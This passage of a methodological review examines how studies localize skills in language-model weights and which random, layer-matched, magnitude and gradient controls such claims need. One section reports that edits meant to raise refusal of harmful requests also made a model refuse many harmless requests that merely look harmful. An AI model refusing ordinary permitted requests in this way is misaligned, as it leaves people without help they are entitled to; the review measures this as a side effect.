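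The table shows the damage to two models, measured by perplexity on ordinary text, after each method zeroed the 30 per cent of rows it ranked least important. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens.

| Rows zeroed | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 18.6 |
| Random, whole model | 762,286 | 7,190,000 |
| Smallest average weight | 1,050,000 | 7,380,000 |
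| Wanda | 360,083 | 19,500,000 |
| Smallest average activation | 139,874 | 65,913 |
| LRP | 830 | 724 |
| Random, LRP's number in each layer | 459 | 649 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 229 |
| Random, integrated gradients' number in each layer | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| LRP and integrated gradients combined | 66 | 187 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes credit for the model's output backwards, layer by layer, to give each row a share. Its advantage over random selection seems to come entirely from how many rows it takes from each layer. On the LLaMA model, LRP seems to beat random selection by a factor of about 900, but when Eswar and colleagues took as many random rows from each layer as LRP had, the random rows did even better than LRP's. The same happened on the Qwen model.

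Integrated gradients passed the same test, with a perplexity 13 to 14 times lower than its layer-matched control on both models. Its ranking within layers must therefore contain useful information. Even so, zeroing this many rows cut the LLaMA model's average accuracy on eight tasks from 67 to 38 per cent. Many of those tasks have only two or four options, so guessing would score about 50 or 25 per cent on them.

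The small difference between LRP and its control could be due to chance, since Eswar and colleagues give one figure for each control and no measure of spread. Results for random rows can vary greatly in this test. On the LLaMA model, one set of random masks with a 5 per cent budget gave a perplexity of 5,647 and another gave 101. The results support a tie better than a real disadvantage for LRP.

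Allocation probably matters so much because damage in an early layer affects every later layer. LRP and integrated gradients assign more importance to early and middle layers, so they leave more rows in those layers intact. Weight magnitude and Wanda assign more importance to late layers, so removing the rows they rank as least important takes more from the early layers.

This can make magnitude an even weaker control than random selection. When Eswar and colleagues zeroed only 5 per cent of the LLaMA model's rows, removing those with the smallest weights gave a perplexity of about 92,000, far worse than either set of random masks. Beating this magnitude control would therefore not show that a localizer is better than chance. At 30 per cent, comparing magnitude with random selection means little because both resulting models are broken. A perplexity above about 128,000, the number of tokens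 in the LLaMA model's vocabulary, is worse than guessing evenly among them.

Consistency also doesn't show that a ranking is correct. Eswar and colleagues scored the rows of the LLaMA model using eight texts and then 128. The rank correlation between the two sample sizes was 0.9998 for Wanda and 0.965 for integrated gradients, yet integrated gradients did far better in the zeroing test.

### Zeroing rows to make a model refuse

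In a second experiment, Eswar and colleagues zeroed rows again, this time to produce a behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests. This tests whether the edit is sufficient for refusal, not whether the rows are necessary for any behaviour.

They began with pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts. For each prompt, they computed how strongly the model favoured words that begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", over words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure". LRP or integrated gradients then estimated how much each row pushed the model towards compliance. The final score has the form

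`score = push on harmful prompts - push on harmless prompts - lambda * importance for ordinary text`

Each term is a percentile rank within the row's layer. The subtraction raises the scores of rows that promote compliance mainly on harmful prompts, and the last term lowers the scores of rows the model needs for general language. Zeroing the highest-scoring rows should make the model refuse more harmful requests and still answer harmless ones.

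For the main control, Eswar and colleagues drew three random masks, each with the same number of rows in each layer as LRP's mask. The next table gives the percentage of harmful requests that LLaMA-3.1-8B refused. The last column comes from a separate random selection whose budget they tuned.

| Type of request | Share of rows LRP zeroed | LRP | Random, layer-matched | Random, tuned budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
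| Hate | 2% | 81.4 | 27.4 | 38.4 |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6 | 26.4 | 29.8 |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8 | 0.3 | 12.0 |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0 | 0.5 | 6.6 |

LRP beat its layer-matched control by 46 to 77 points, a much larger difference than in most experiments that train a chosen subset. The allocation of weights across layers can't explain this difference, but part of it arises because the control made the model refuse less. The unedited model already refused 48.8 per cent of the hate requests. LRP raised that rate by about 33 points and random zeroing lowered it by about 21, which together give LRP's 54-point lead.

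Some controls may have failed because they broke the model. Zeroing a random 10 per cent of rows in the base version of this model raised its perplexity to more than 20,000. If the medical and legal controls did similar damage, the models could no longer write a recognizable refusal. Eswar and colleagues measure only how often the models refuse under these controls, so the size of the damage is unclear. LRP's mask was partly protected from this problem because its score avoids rows that matter for ordinary text. A fairer control would draw the same number of rows from each layer as LRP's mask, chosen at random from rows with equally low importance for ordinary text.

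The random selection with its own budget is less open to this objection, because Eswar and colleagues required its perplexity to stay at or below 100. With this selection, the model still refused far fewer harmful requests than with LRP. The pattern also held on three other models. Random rows changed the refusal rate for hate requests from 44 to 50 per cent on one model, from 42 to 38 on another and from 65 to 62 on the third. Integrated gradients raised it to between 91 and 94 per cent on all three. The researchers could choose from 36 combinations of lambda and budget for the attribution methods and only a few budgets for the random selection, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of 28 points or more.

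The rows are less specific to harmful requests than they appear from these figures. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, the unedited LLaMA model refused about 30 per cent. After the attribution edits it refused 57 to 88 per cent. The edits for hate and crime also lowered the model's school mathematics score from 51 by 22 to 34 points. The medical and legal edits with LRP reduced that score to zero, so their high refusal rates come from badly damaged models.

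LRP and integrated gradients achieved refusal with mostly different rows. The Jaccard overlap between their top 1 per cent was between 0.03 and 0.06 on every model and type of request, compared with 0.005 expected by chance. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many subsets can produce refusal and explicitly make no claim of necessity or uniqueness. The methods still share 6 to 11 per cent of their rows, and those shared rows might contribute disproportionately to refusal. Zeroing only the shared rows, and then only the others, could test this.

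The localizers also rank differently on the two kinds of test. LRP was no better than its layer-matched control at finding dispensable rows, but it was far better at finding rows for refusal. A localizer therefore has to be compared with its control on the particular behaviour it is meant to locate, because its results on ordinary text don't show whether it has located that behaviour.

### Copying fine-tuned weights into the original model

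Copying tests sufficiency more directly than zeroing because it adds the trained values without removing anything else. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, call this grafting. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 13 classification tasks, then copied some of the changed weights back into the original:

`theta_grafted = theta_original + m * (theta_tuned - theta_original)`

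The mask m selects the region to copy. It starts with the weights that changed most during fine-tuning, and gradient descent then adjusts it to reduce the task loss. With 0.01 per cent of the weights (fewer than 8,500), the grafted models kept at least 95 per cent of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task in the main comparison. When the regions were this small, the learned region did much better than random weights or the weights that had changed most.

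How much a weight changes in fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to its importance when the budget is small. The result does not show that random weights are worse to train. In a model of similar size, Xu and Zhang trained a random 0.01 per cent of the weights and came within two points of full fine-tuning once they had tuned the learning rate. Panigrahi and colleagues retrained their learned region but do not report retraining a random one. The table shows F1 for QQP and accuracy for the other three tasks.

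| Task | Full fine-tuning | Learned region, copied | Learned region, retrained | Biases, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.2 | 92.4 |
| AGNews | 92.7 | 91.1 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| QNLI | 88.0 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 87.8 |
| QQP | 79.6 | 76.3 | 78.1 | 79.4 |

Biases are constants that a model adds to the outputs of its matrices, and they make up about 0.1 per cent of its weights. Training only the biases worked about as well as full fine-tuning. But when Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model and copied only its biases into the original model, they could not recover the skill. Full fine-tuning therefore stores most of what the model learns in other weights.

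The search for the region may itself learn part of the task, because it uses the task's own loss to choose among about 85 million possible changes. The random and most-changed regions are chosen without that loss. The grafted models' predictions suggest that the region mostly carries over what fine-tuning had learned. They agreed with the fine-tuned models on about 95 per cent of labels in single-sentence tasks and 89 per cent in two-sentence tasks. This evidence is limited, since accurate models will agree on many easy examples anyway. A stricter control would run the same search on a model fine-tuned for an unrelated task. If it found a region that solved the original task, the search would be doing some of the learning.

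Whether a small region exists also depends on the optimizer. Panigrahi and colleagues found sparse regions that worked after training with plain gradient descent but not after training with AdamW. When they added a penalty on the total change in the weights, AdamW also produced them. Where a skill is stored therefore depends on the training run, and another run on the same data may spread it over many more weights.

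*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies copying to larger models and larger units. It copies attention heads or MLP neurons from an instruction-tuned Llama model into its base version, which follows instructions less well. The copy includes a neuron's weights in all three MLP matrices, or a head's query and output weights.

Their score measures whether a copied component restores an internal signal associated with an instruction. They find the direction of that signal by comparing the tuned model's activations with and without the instruction, and then compute how similar each model's activations are to it:

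`effect = (similarity after copying - base similarity) / (tuned similarity - base similarity)`

An effect of 1 means the copied component closes the whole gap. Sun and colleagues compare copying weights with activation patching, which copies a component's activation from the tuned model but leaves the weights unchanged. A component's activation can be important only because it passes on a signal that earlier weights created.

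Activation patching and weight patching selected different components. In a task where the model had to answer entirely in capital letters, activation patching tended to select attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching tended to select neurons in earlier layers. Removing a few of the heads badly hurt performance, but copying them into the base model recovered little of it. Removing the early neurons hurt performance more, and copying them restored much more.

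This comparison somewhat favours weight patching, because the test copies weights and weight patching selects components by the effect of copying their weights. Sun and colleagues also include random selection in their comparison across six tasks, although they mainly discuss the contrast between the two localizers. Weight patching favours early neurons, so random neurons drawn from the whole model could do worse because they are in different layers. Random neurons matched by layer would test the choice of neurons, as would the neurons whose weights changed most in tuning, which can be found without patching.

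Their best evidence for specificity comes from testing each task's neurons on the other tasks. They located 2,000 neurons for each of the six tasks, copied each set into the base model and tested it on all six. Recovery was usually strongest on the set's own task, especially with weight patching. All the sets came from the same localizer and had the same budget, so the difference must come from the task used to select them. Some recovery on other tasks suggests that the tasks also share neurons.

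Sun and colleagues then copied only the top 5 per cent of components. This restored a substantial part of the tuned model's performance, and weight patching consistently beat activation patching. The components that weight patching selected are therefore sufficient for part of the behaviour, but the comparison included no random or most-changed subset of the same size. The results also cover only tasks for which Sun and colleagues could find a reliable internal direction, so other tasks may not have such compact components.

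### Editing one layer instead of another

Model editing calculates new weight values for a particular fact, so it falls between training a subset of weights and copying existing ones. Hase and colleagues tested whether Causal Tracing identifies the best place for such an edit. They used GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion weights, and 652 facts that it already answered correctly. Their main editing method was ROME, which changes the second matrix of one MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

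They measured success as the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability:

`rewrite score = (probability after - probability before) / (1 - probability before)`

If an edit raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.99, the score is 0.97 / 0.98, or about 0.99. Each fact was edited at nine layers, and the scores were compared with the amount of information Causal Tracing had detected at each layer.

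Hase and colleagues found that at layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing results (correlation -0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. In their regressions predicting the rewrite score, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

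These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last. Much of the 94.7 per cent may therefore reflect failed edits in the last layer, and little variation was left for tracing to explain. Still, tracing accounted for only about 2 per cent of the remaining variation.

Further experiments make the ceiling a less likely explanation. Hase and colleagues tried three other editing procedures and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these conditions, the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 points. The relationship was clearest when the edit had to restore the right answer from a garbled prompt, as Causal Tracing does, and tracing still added only about 3 points there.

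Causal Tracing restored the signals of five neighbouring layers at once, while ROME edited only one, but this difference does not explain the result either. Edits to the same five layers were no more closely related to the tracing results. Restricting the analysis to facts whose tracing results were concentrated in a few layers also did not strengthen the relationship.

The control in this study is another layer, not a random subset of weights, because the localization claim is about layers. ROME also calculates one coordinated change to a whole matrix, so restricting it to scattered weights would make it a different editing method. GPT-J's corresponding matrices are all the same size, so changing the layer keeps the number of edited weights, the unit and the method fixed. With only 28 layers, researchers can test many alternatives directly instead of relying on a random draw.

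This design tests allocation across layers, but not whether particular neurons or weights within a layer matter. Successful edits at many layers show that editing any one of them can be sufficient, so the traced layer is not the only place where an edit can work. They do not show that the model would still produce the original fact without the traced layer's contribution.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in others, though they still regard Causal Tracing as useful evidence about where a model carries facts during a prediction. Sun and colleagues' distinction between activations and weights offers a related explanation. Tracing measures the signal at a layer, but an earlier component may have produced that signal. In that case, even a correct trace would not identify the weights that store the fact.

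Boglioni and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues, together with Lee and colleagues' work on unlearning, as showing that success does not depend on targeting the located weights. For editing, this conclusion is broader than the evidence, which covers Causal Tracing and one similar method, both applied to whole layers. Guo and colleagues used other methods to locate lookup MLPs, which beat random MLPs on multiple-choice questions. Hase and colleagues tested reworded prompts and neighbouring facts, but not multiple-choice questions or retraining, so their edits could have differed in ways they did not measure.

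## Which controls does a localization claim need, and which studies have run them?

Studies so far have compared the parameter subsets they located with full fine-tuning, random weights, other layers or subsets chosen by other localization methods. Each comparison rules out a different explanation for a good result, so two studies can report the same advantage with very different evidence for it. Running all the controls on one task can show how much of the advantage each explanation accounts for.

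### Dividing a gain into steps

In this invented example, a team fine-tunes a model on one task using six parameter subsets. All but the first have the same budget, and the last four also have the same number of weights in each layer and module type.

| Weights the team trains | Score | Step | What the step measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | | |
| Random, whole model | 66 | +6 | Sparsity |
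| Random, layer-matched | 69 | +3 | Allocation |
| Magnitude, better direction | 69 | 0 | A preference for large or small weights |
| Gradient size | 70 | +1 | A cheap score from the task data |
| Located | 71 | +1 | Anything else the localizer adds |

The score rises by 11 points from the first row to the last. Training fewer weights accounts for 6 of those points, and choosing the localizer's layers and modules accounts for 3. Only the last 2 points depend on which weights the team trains within each layer, and a single gradient calculation is enough to get 1 of those 2. Without the four middle rows, the team would probably credit the localizer with all 11.

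The magnitude control needs both directions because the largest and smallest weights can give very different results. Suppose the localizer scores 71, the smallest weights 69 and the largest 62. A team that tried only the largest would conclude that its localizer beats magnitude by 9 points, when the margin over the smallest is only 2. The team should choose between the two directions using validation data set aside for such decisions, not the test questions.

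Magnitude and gradient size are alternative ways to choose parameters, so each needs its own comparison with the layer-matched random subset. If the better magnitude subset had scored only 65, the gradient subset would have beaten it by 5 points, but choosing by gradient would still have added 1 point over the random subset.

Steps can also be negative. If the layer-matched random subset scores below the whole-model one, the localizer has chosen bad layers. If the located subset scores below the layer-matched one, the localizer's ranking within layers is worse than random.

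The small steps are also the hardest to measure. If repeated runs with the same subset have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The team would need about 16 runs of each subset to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 1-point difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would need far fewer runs to detect the 6-point step.

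The controls a study needs depend on its claim. To show that a small parameter budget is enough, a study needs only full fine-tuning and random subsets. A claim about layers needs random subsets both with and without the localizer's per-layer allocation, while a claim about particular weights needs random subsets with that allocation. Developers who say that their localizer is worth the extra effort need the gradient-based control.

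### When a gradient control is itself a localizer

A gradient score uses the task data to choose weights, so it is a simple localizer as well as a control. If a proposed localization method performs only as well as the gradient score, the interpretation depends on the claim being tested.

If a study claims that an elaborate localizer such as WAGLE or MemFlex finds better weights than a simple one, the gradient score alone could explain its results, so a tie with gradient-based selection counts against the claim.

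A tie with the gradient control does not refute a claim that only says the choice of weights matters. Suppose the located subset in the example had scored 69 and the gradient subset 70. The localizer would have failed, but some weights would still be better to train than others in the same layers. The evidence that the choice doesn't matter would be random subsets doing as well as any chosen one.

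Neither result shows that the chosen weights are specific to the task. Showing this requires a cross-task control, which is a subset that the same localizer selects for a different task. Sun and colleagues used one in their test with copied neurons.

### Five methods and the controls they used

Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, tried to improve a model's school mathematics by training a small circuit. For each problem, they generated one correct and one incorrect solution and found the token that determined which one the model produced. They then searched for attention heads and MLP neurons whose output, when doubled, made the model favour the right token. They trained only these components, for 50 steps, to make the model favour the right tokens over the wrong ones.

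They also ran the same training with no mask. The table gives accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, a set of problems made from templates, for the better of two methods for finding the decisive token.

| Model | Before training | With the mask | Without the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9 | 79.4 | 80.6 |

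The mask made little difference here. With the other way of finding the token, the unmasked version was ahead on three of the four models, once by 6.2 points. The gains therefore seem to come from the choice of training tokens rather than from restricting the update. The mask might still protect other abilities, but the evidence is mixed. On average, the masked models scored about 1 point higher than the unmasked ones on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and slightly lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

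The study does not include a random, magnitude or gradient mask. Training only the located circuit does not beat full training, but a random mask would still be informative. The circuit contains only 0.17 to 1.59 per cent of the components in these runs. If random sets of the same size learned much less, the circuit would be an unusually good set of components to train at that size.

In *LoKI*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model further with as little damage as possible to what it already knows. They divided the second matrix of each MLP into groups of weights, each producing one value in the MLP's output. They scored each group's importance with integrated gradients on MMLU questions, then trained the lowest-scoring groups, taking the same number of groups from every layer.

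The two controls used the same budget but selected groups without regard to layer, one taking the lowest-scoring groups in the whole model and the other the highest-scoring. An earlier version of the paper, *LoKI* (2025), also reports the search-ranking results. The next table shows results for a Qwen model with half a billion weights after training to rank search results. Forgetting is the average relative drop in performance on six general tests. The last column compares the ordering of the top ten results with that of a fully fine-tuned model.

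| Trained groups (10% of all) | Forgetting | Search quality |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores, equal number per layer | 8.9% | -2.2% |
| Lowest scores, any layer | 30.5% | -3.0% |
| Highest scores, any layer | 39.0% | -1.2% |

The first two rows are an unusually direct test of allocation. Both use low scores, but spreading the groups evenly across the layers cut forgetting by 22 points and slightly improved the search results. Wang and colleagues ran no random control, so we don't know whether the scores helped within each layer.

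A zeroing test on an 8-billion-weight Llama model also lacked a random control. Zeroing the highest-scoring 1 per cent of groups reduced the six test scores by an average of 37 per cent, against 11 per cent for the lowest-scoring groups. The ranking therefore separates more important groups from less important ones. But zeroing the lowest-scoring groups still cut the model's school mathematics score from 84 to 58, and it is unknown whether zeroing a random 1 per cent would have done more or less damage.

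*Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi, 2025) introduces TaLoS, which trains only the weights with the lowest diagonal Fisher scores, meaning those that affect the model's output least. TaLoS is meant for task arithmetic, in which researchers add the weight changes from separate training runs to combine skills, or subtract them to remove one. The changes should interfere less if each run alters only weights that have little effect on the model's other outputs.

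The same weights seem unimportant for many tasks. Iurada and colleagues zeroed the 10 per cent of weights with the lowest scores on one task, then tested the model on others. A large version of the language model T5 kept between 98 and 102 per cent of its original accuracy, whichever task they used to choose the weights. A smaller image model kept between 85 and 118 per cent.

Unlike most localizers, TaLoS looks for weights that are safe to change on any task, so a good result with another task's mask supports the method. The relevant controls are a layer-matched random mask and a mask of the smallest weights, which may also be safe to change. Another useful comparison would be FISH Mask, which trains the weights with the highest Fisher scores. If training the highest-scoring weights and training the lowest-scoring weights both beat full fine-tuning by a similar amount, sparsity would explain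 the gain better than the ranking does.

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) included a random control in *LOFIT*. Their method freezes the model's weights and trains a vector to add to the output of each selected attention head. To choose the heads, it first learns a scaling factor for every number in every head's output, then picks the 3 per cent of heads with the largest factors.

The table compares five ways of choosing the same number of heads. The scores are averages over three tests: TruthfulQA, MQuAKE (reasoning from altered facts) and CLUTRR (family relationships).

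| Selected heads | Gemma-7B | Llama 2-7B | Llama 2-13B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the layers that probes rank highest | 67.1 | 70.7 | 63.7 | 67.2 |
| Random | 68.8 | 68.8 | 70.7 | 69.4 |
| With the largest vectors after training all heads | 71.5 | 70.9 | 67.4 | 69.9 |
| That probes rank highest individually | 70.2 | 72.5 | 72.9 | 71.9 |
| LOFIT | 72.2 | 73.7 | 74.2 | 73.4 |

LOFIT beat random head selection by 4 points on average, with leads of 6.4 points on TruthfulQA, 4.9 on MQuAKE and only 0.5 on CLUTRR, where the base task may be easy enough that almost any heads would work. Choosing whole layers with probes did worse than choosing heads at random, so a localizer can also hurt performance.

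Yin and colleagues also ran the cross-task control. On TruthfulQA, the models averaged 58.4 with heads located for TruthfulQA, 52.0 with random heads and 50.5 with heads located for the other two tasks. The localizer had therefore selected heads specific to TruthfulQA, not just heads that are easy to train.

How the heads are spread across layers is also a less likely explanation. Yin and colleagues tried drawing an equal number of random heads from each layer, and drawing more from important layers. They report that both did worse than drawing from the whole model, but they give no scores, and neither scheme exactly copies LOFIT's allocation. The main weakness of the random control is that they searched for LOFIT's learning rates but do not report a separate search for the random heads, or how many random sets they drew. Each set contains only 16 to 48 heads, so results could differ a lot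 between draws.

*Keystone neurons.* Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive controls of the five, in a zeroing experiment in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*. They call each row or column of a weight matrix a neuron. They found the neurons that were highly active on all four of their prompts, each on a different subject, then zeroed a growing share of these neurons until the model stopped working. The table gives scores for an 8-billion-weight Llama model on MMLU and on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

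| Neurons zeroed | MMLU | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 49.6 |
| 90 keystone neurons | 0 | 0 |
| 90 random neurons | 70.6 | 48.6 |
| 90 neurons with the largest weights | 67.6 | 29.5 |
| 14,272 random neurons | 49.7 | 13.0 |
| 144,064 random neurons | 0 | 0 |

Ji and colleagues chose the number of keystone neurons by looking for a collapse, so the collapse alone is not surprising. The random control is more informative, because matching the effect required zeroing about 1,600 times as many neurons chosen at random. Zeroing random neurons from a single type of matrix also did little damage, so the keystone neurons are unlikely to matter only because of the modules they are in.

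Weight magnitude explains more of the result in some models than in others. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, zeroing the neurons with the largest weights cut the MMLU score from 75.7 to 45.2 and the MATH500 score from 74.8 to 10.8. A comparison with random neurons alone would have made the keystone neurons look more distinctive than they are.

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that had lost its knowledge but could still answer would score about 25 per cent. The models that scored zero presumably no longer produced answers in a form the test could parse. On one Qwen model, all the accuracy scores fell to zero although perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. The neurons are clearly necessary for usable answers, but these scores do not show that the knowledge is stored in them.

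In the same study, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned only the keystone neurons and compared the result with full fine-tuning. They did not fine-tune a random subset for comparison, so the thorough controls in the zeroing experiment don't support the claim about training.

### Making the comparison fair

Each subset needs its own learning rate. Smaller subsets usually need higher ones, and subsets of the same size can differ too, as Lee and colleagues found for random and located value vectors. If the best rate for a subset is the highest or lowest one tried, the search should extend past it.

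Ji and colleagues fine-tuned with the same learning rate, 0.00002, for both keystone and full training. On the 8-billion-parameter model, full training on mathematics lowered the MATH500 score from 49.6 to 31.4, while keystone training left it at 51.2. Most of this 20-point difference comes from the drop under full training, which a lower learning rate might have prevented. Keystone training gained only 1.6 points over the model before fine-tuning, less than the standard error of about 2.2 points for a test with 500 problems. It clearly improved the model's classification of unsafe prompts, raising accuracy from 71.5 to 82.8 per cent, compared with 75.7 per cent for full training.

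All subsets should also get the same amount of tuning. If every setting is equally good and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 36 runs will be about 2.1 points above the average, and the best of three about 0.8. A team that tries 36 settings for its located subset and three for the control can therefore expect a lead of more than a point by chance. Choosing settings on validation data and then rerunning the chosen ones with a new seed removes most of this advantage.

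Trying six learning rates on each of 19 random masks would take 114 runs. Large random masks of single weights behave much alike, so a team could instead try the six rates on two spare masks, then run each of the 19 once at the chosen rate, for a total of 31 runs. Masks of larger units, such as heads or whole MLPs, may need separate searches.

Studies should report the size of the update, because training one subset may cause less forgetting simply because its weights change less. The useful measures are the total distance the weights moved, the average distance per trained weight, and the change in the model's outputs on neutral text. The average depends on which weights it includes. Ji and colleagues report that the keystone weights moved by an average of 0.00027 in full training but by only 0.00000005 when they were the only weights trained. They interpret this as evidence that tiny adjustments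 to these neurons are enough.

That figure is suspiciously small, since AdamW can move a trained weight by about 0.00002 in a single step. Ji and colleagues describe the averages as covering keystone and non-keystone "blocks". If a keystone block includes the frozen weights around the keystone neurons, they would pull the average close to zero. Keystone neurons make up 0.0072 per cent of this model's neurons, and 0.0072 per cent of 0.00027 is about 0.00000002, close to the reported figure. The trained weights may therefore have moved as far as they do in full training.

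A localization claim usually needs controls at more than one budget, because a tie or a lead at one subset size may not hold at another. Yin and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off once LOFIT used 10 to 20 per cent of heads, but they report the random control only at 3 per cent. Random heads might have caught up at the larger budgets. Wang and colleagues tested their own method at four budgets but its controls at only one. They also lowered the learning rate at the two largest budgets, so the smaller amount of forgetting there may come from the lower rate.

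A study that measures both learning and forgetting should compare whole trade-off curves. In the LoKI experiment, the highest-scoring groups gave the best search results and the most forgetting. There might have been less forgetting if training had stopped when their search results matched those of the layer-balanced subset. Measuring both outcomes at several stopping points could test this, which a single pair of scores cannot do. The lowest-scoring groups chosen from any layer are easier to judge because they did worse than the layer-balanced subset on both measures.

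Localization claims about unlearning also need resurfacing attacks, which try to recover the forgotten information. All the subsets need to reach the same level of forgetting before the attack, and the baseline needs to be a model trained without the forget set.

### How many random masks are enough?

A simple way to compare one located mask with several random ones is to rank their scores. If the located mask is no better than a random one, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With m random masks, the one-sided p-value is

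`p = (1 + number of random masks that score at least as high) / (m + 1)`

The p-value is the chance that the located mask would rank at least this high if its location gave it no advantage. If the mask beats all m random masks, p is 1/(m + 1), the smallest value the test can give.

| Random masks | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.10 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 |

With three random masks, a localizer no better than chance will rank first a quarter of the time. With 19, it will rank first one time in 20, giving p = 0.05. If one of the 19 random masks scores higher than the located one, p rises to 2/20, or 0.10. If a study would also report the located mask coming last, it needs a two-sided test, which doubles the p-value and raises the number of random masks required to reach 0.05 to 39.

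The test works only if all the masks get the same treatment. Each needs one run with its own training seed, and the random masks must match whatever the claim holds fixed, such as the number of weights per layer. Averaging the located mask's score over five seeds while running each random mask once would make their scores vary by different amounts.

Testing on several tasks can make up for having few random masks. If a located mask beats three random ones on each of three tasks, the probability of this happening by luck is 1/4 x 1/4 x 1/4, or about 0.016. This holds only if the team draws new random masks for each task and the results are independent.

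Ranks don't measure how far the located mask's score is from those of the random masks, so a study with few random masks may learn more by using the standard deviation of their scores. This also assumes that the scores are normally distributed. With three random masks, the located mask has to be about 5 standard deviations from their average for a two-sided p-value of 0.05. With 19, the required distance falls to about 2.2, because 19 scores give a much better estimate of the average and the spread. The gaps of 0.04 to 0.07 that Lee and colleagues found on OLMo, against a standard deviation of 0.001, easily pass this test with three draws.

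### How can a study show that location makes no difference?

Researchers need an equivalence test to support a claim of "no difference", because a high p-value is not enough. An equivalence test shows whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter.

To test whether two subsets are equivalent, researchers first choose a margin, ideally before seeing the results. Suppose a team decides that a difference of less than 2 points would be too small to justify using its localizer. It then calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval for the located subset's score minus the random subset's. If the whole interval lies between -2 and +2, the team can call the subsets equivalent at the 5 per cent level. The interval is 90 per cent because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5 per cent level. One tests whether the difference is below +2, and the other tests whether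 it is above -2.

For example, five located runs and five random ones might give an average lead of 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.6. The 90 per cent interval would run from about -0.7 to 1.5, so the subsets would be equivalent for this purpose. If the standard error were 1.2, the interval would run from about -1.8 to 2.6. The team would have shown neither a difference nor equivalence and would need more runs.

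Lee and colleagues' experiment with planted value vectors is a good candidate for an equivalence test because its main result is a tie. The 90 per cent interval for the planted vectors' average lead in AUES across the eight combinations of model and loss is about -0.004 to +0.003. That would establish equivalence within a margin of 0.01, which is a quarter of the smallest gap between random vectors and the existing localizers on OLMo. For forget quality (MU95), the interval is about -0.3 to +0.4. Both intervals treat the eight combinations as independent, although they share models and data. Averaging could also hide a real advantage under one loss that is cancelled by a disadvantage under another.

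### Which studies ran which controls?

The next table lists the controls each study compared with its chosen subset. A study that ran two quite different experiments has a row for each.

| Study | Controls | Tuning and random masks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | | | |
| Zhu and colleagues | All weights; layer-matched; smallest weights | One score per mask | Lead of 0.9 to 1.5 points |
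| Choudhary and colleagues | Gradient; both magnitudes in a side test | Shared learning rate; no random mask in the main test | Lead of about 10 points over gradient |
| Chen and colleagues | All weights; random with the same attention-to-MLP ratio | Nine budgets | Tie with random on arithmetic |
| Chen, Zhu and Wang | All weights; random | Shared learning rate | Lead of 1 to 55 points over random |
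| Zhang and colleagues | All weights; random | Shared learning rate | Lead of 24 points over random |
| Yin and colleagues | Random; heads from other tasks | Random arm's tuning and number of sets not reported | Lead of 4 points over random |
| Prakash and colleagues | All weights | Seven learning rates; three seeds; no random mask | Mask adds little or nothing |
| Wang and colleagues | All weights; highest and lowest scores from any layer | Controls at one budget; no random mask | Allocation helps; ranking within layers untested |
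| Ji and colleagues, training | All weights | Shared learning rate; no random mask | Better than full training; location untested |
| **Unlearning** | | | |
| Guo and colleagues | All weights; random components; random MLPs | Rate not tuned for random MLPs; number of sets not reported | Lead on multiple-choice questions |
| Torkzadehmahani and colleagues | Layer-matched; gradient | Unlearning method chosen for each localizer | Lead over both |
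| Lee and colleagues, existing localizers | Random | Rate tuned for each method; three draws | Random ties or wins |
| Lee and colleagues, planted knowledge | Random, no shared weights | Five seeds | Tie |
| Qian and colleagues | Random; other localizers | Shared optimizer | Random does well on TOFU, badly on planted data |
| Boglioni and colleagues | Other unlearning methods | No random mask | Planted mask lasts well; location untested |
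| Chen, Hsieh and colleagues | Largest weights | No random deletion | Deleting the largest weights ruins the model |
| **Zeroing, copying and editing** | | | |
| Chang and colleagues | Chance rate of finding injected neurons | No training | Some localizers do well |
| Eswar and colleagues, dispensable rows | Random; layer-matched; smallest weights | One figure per control | Integrated gradients win; LRP does not |
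| Eswar and colleagues, refusal | Random; layer-matched | Three layer-matched masks; budget tuned for the other control | Lead of 46 to 77 points over layer-matched |
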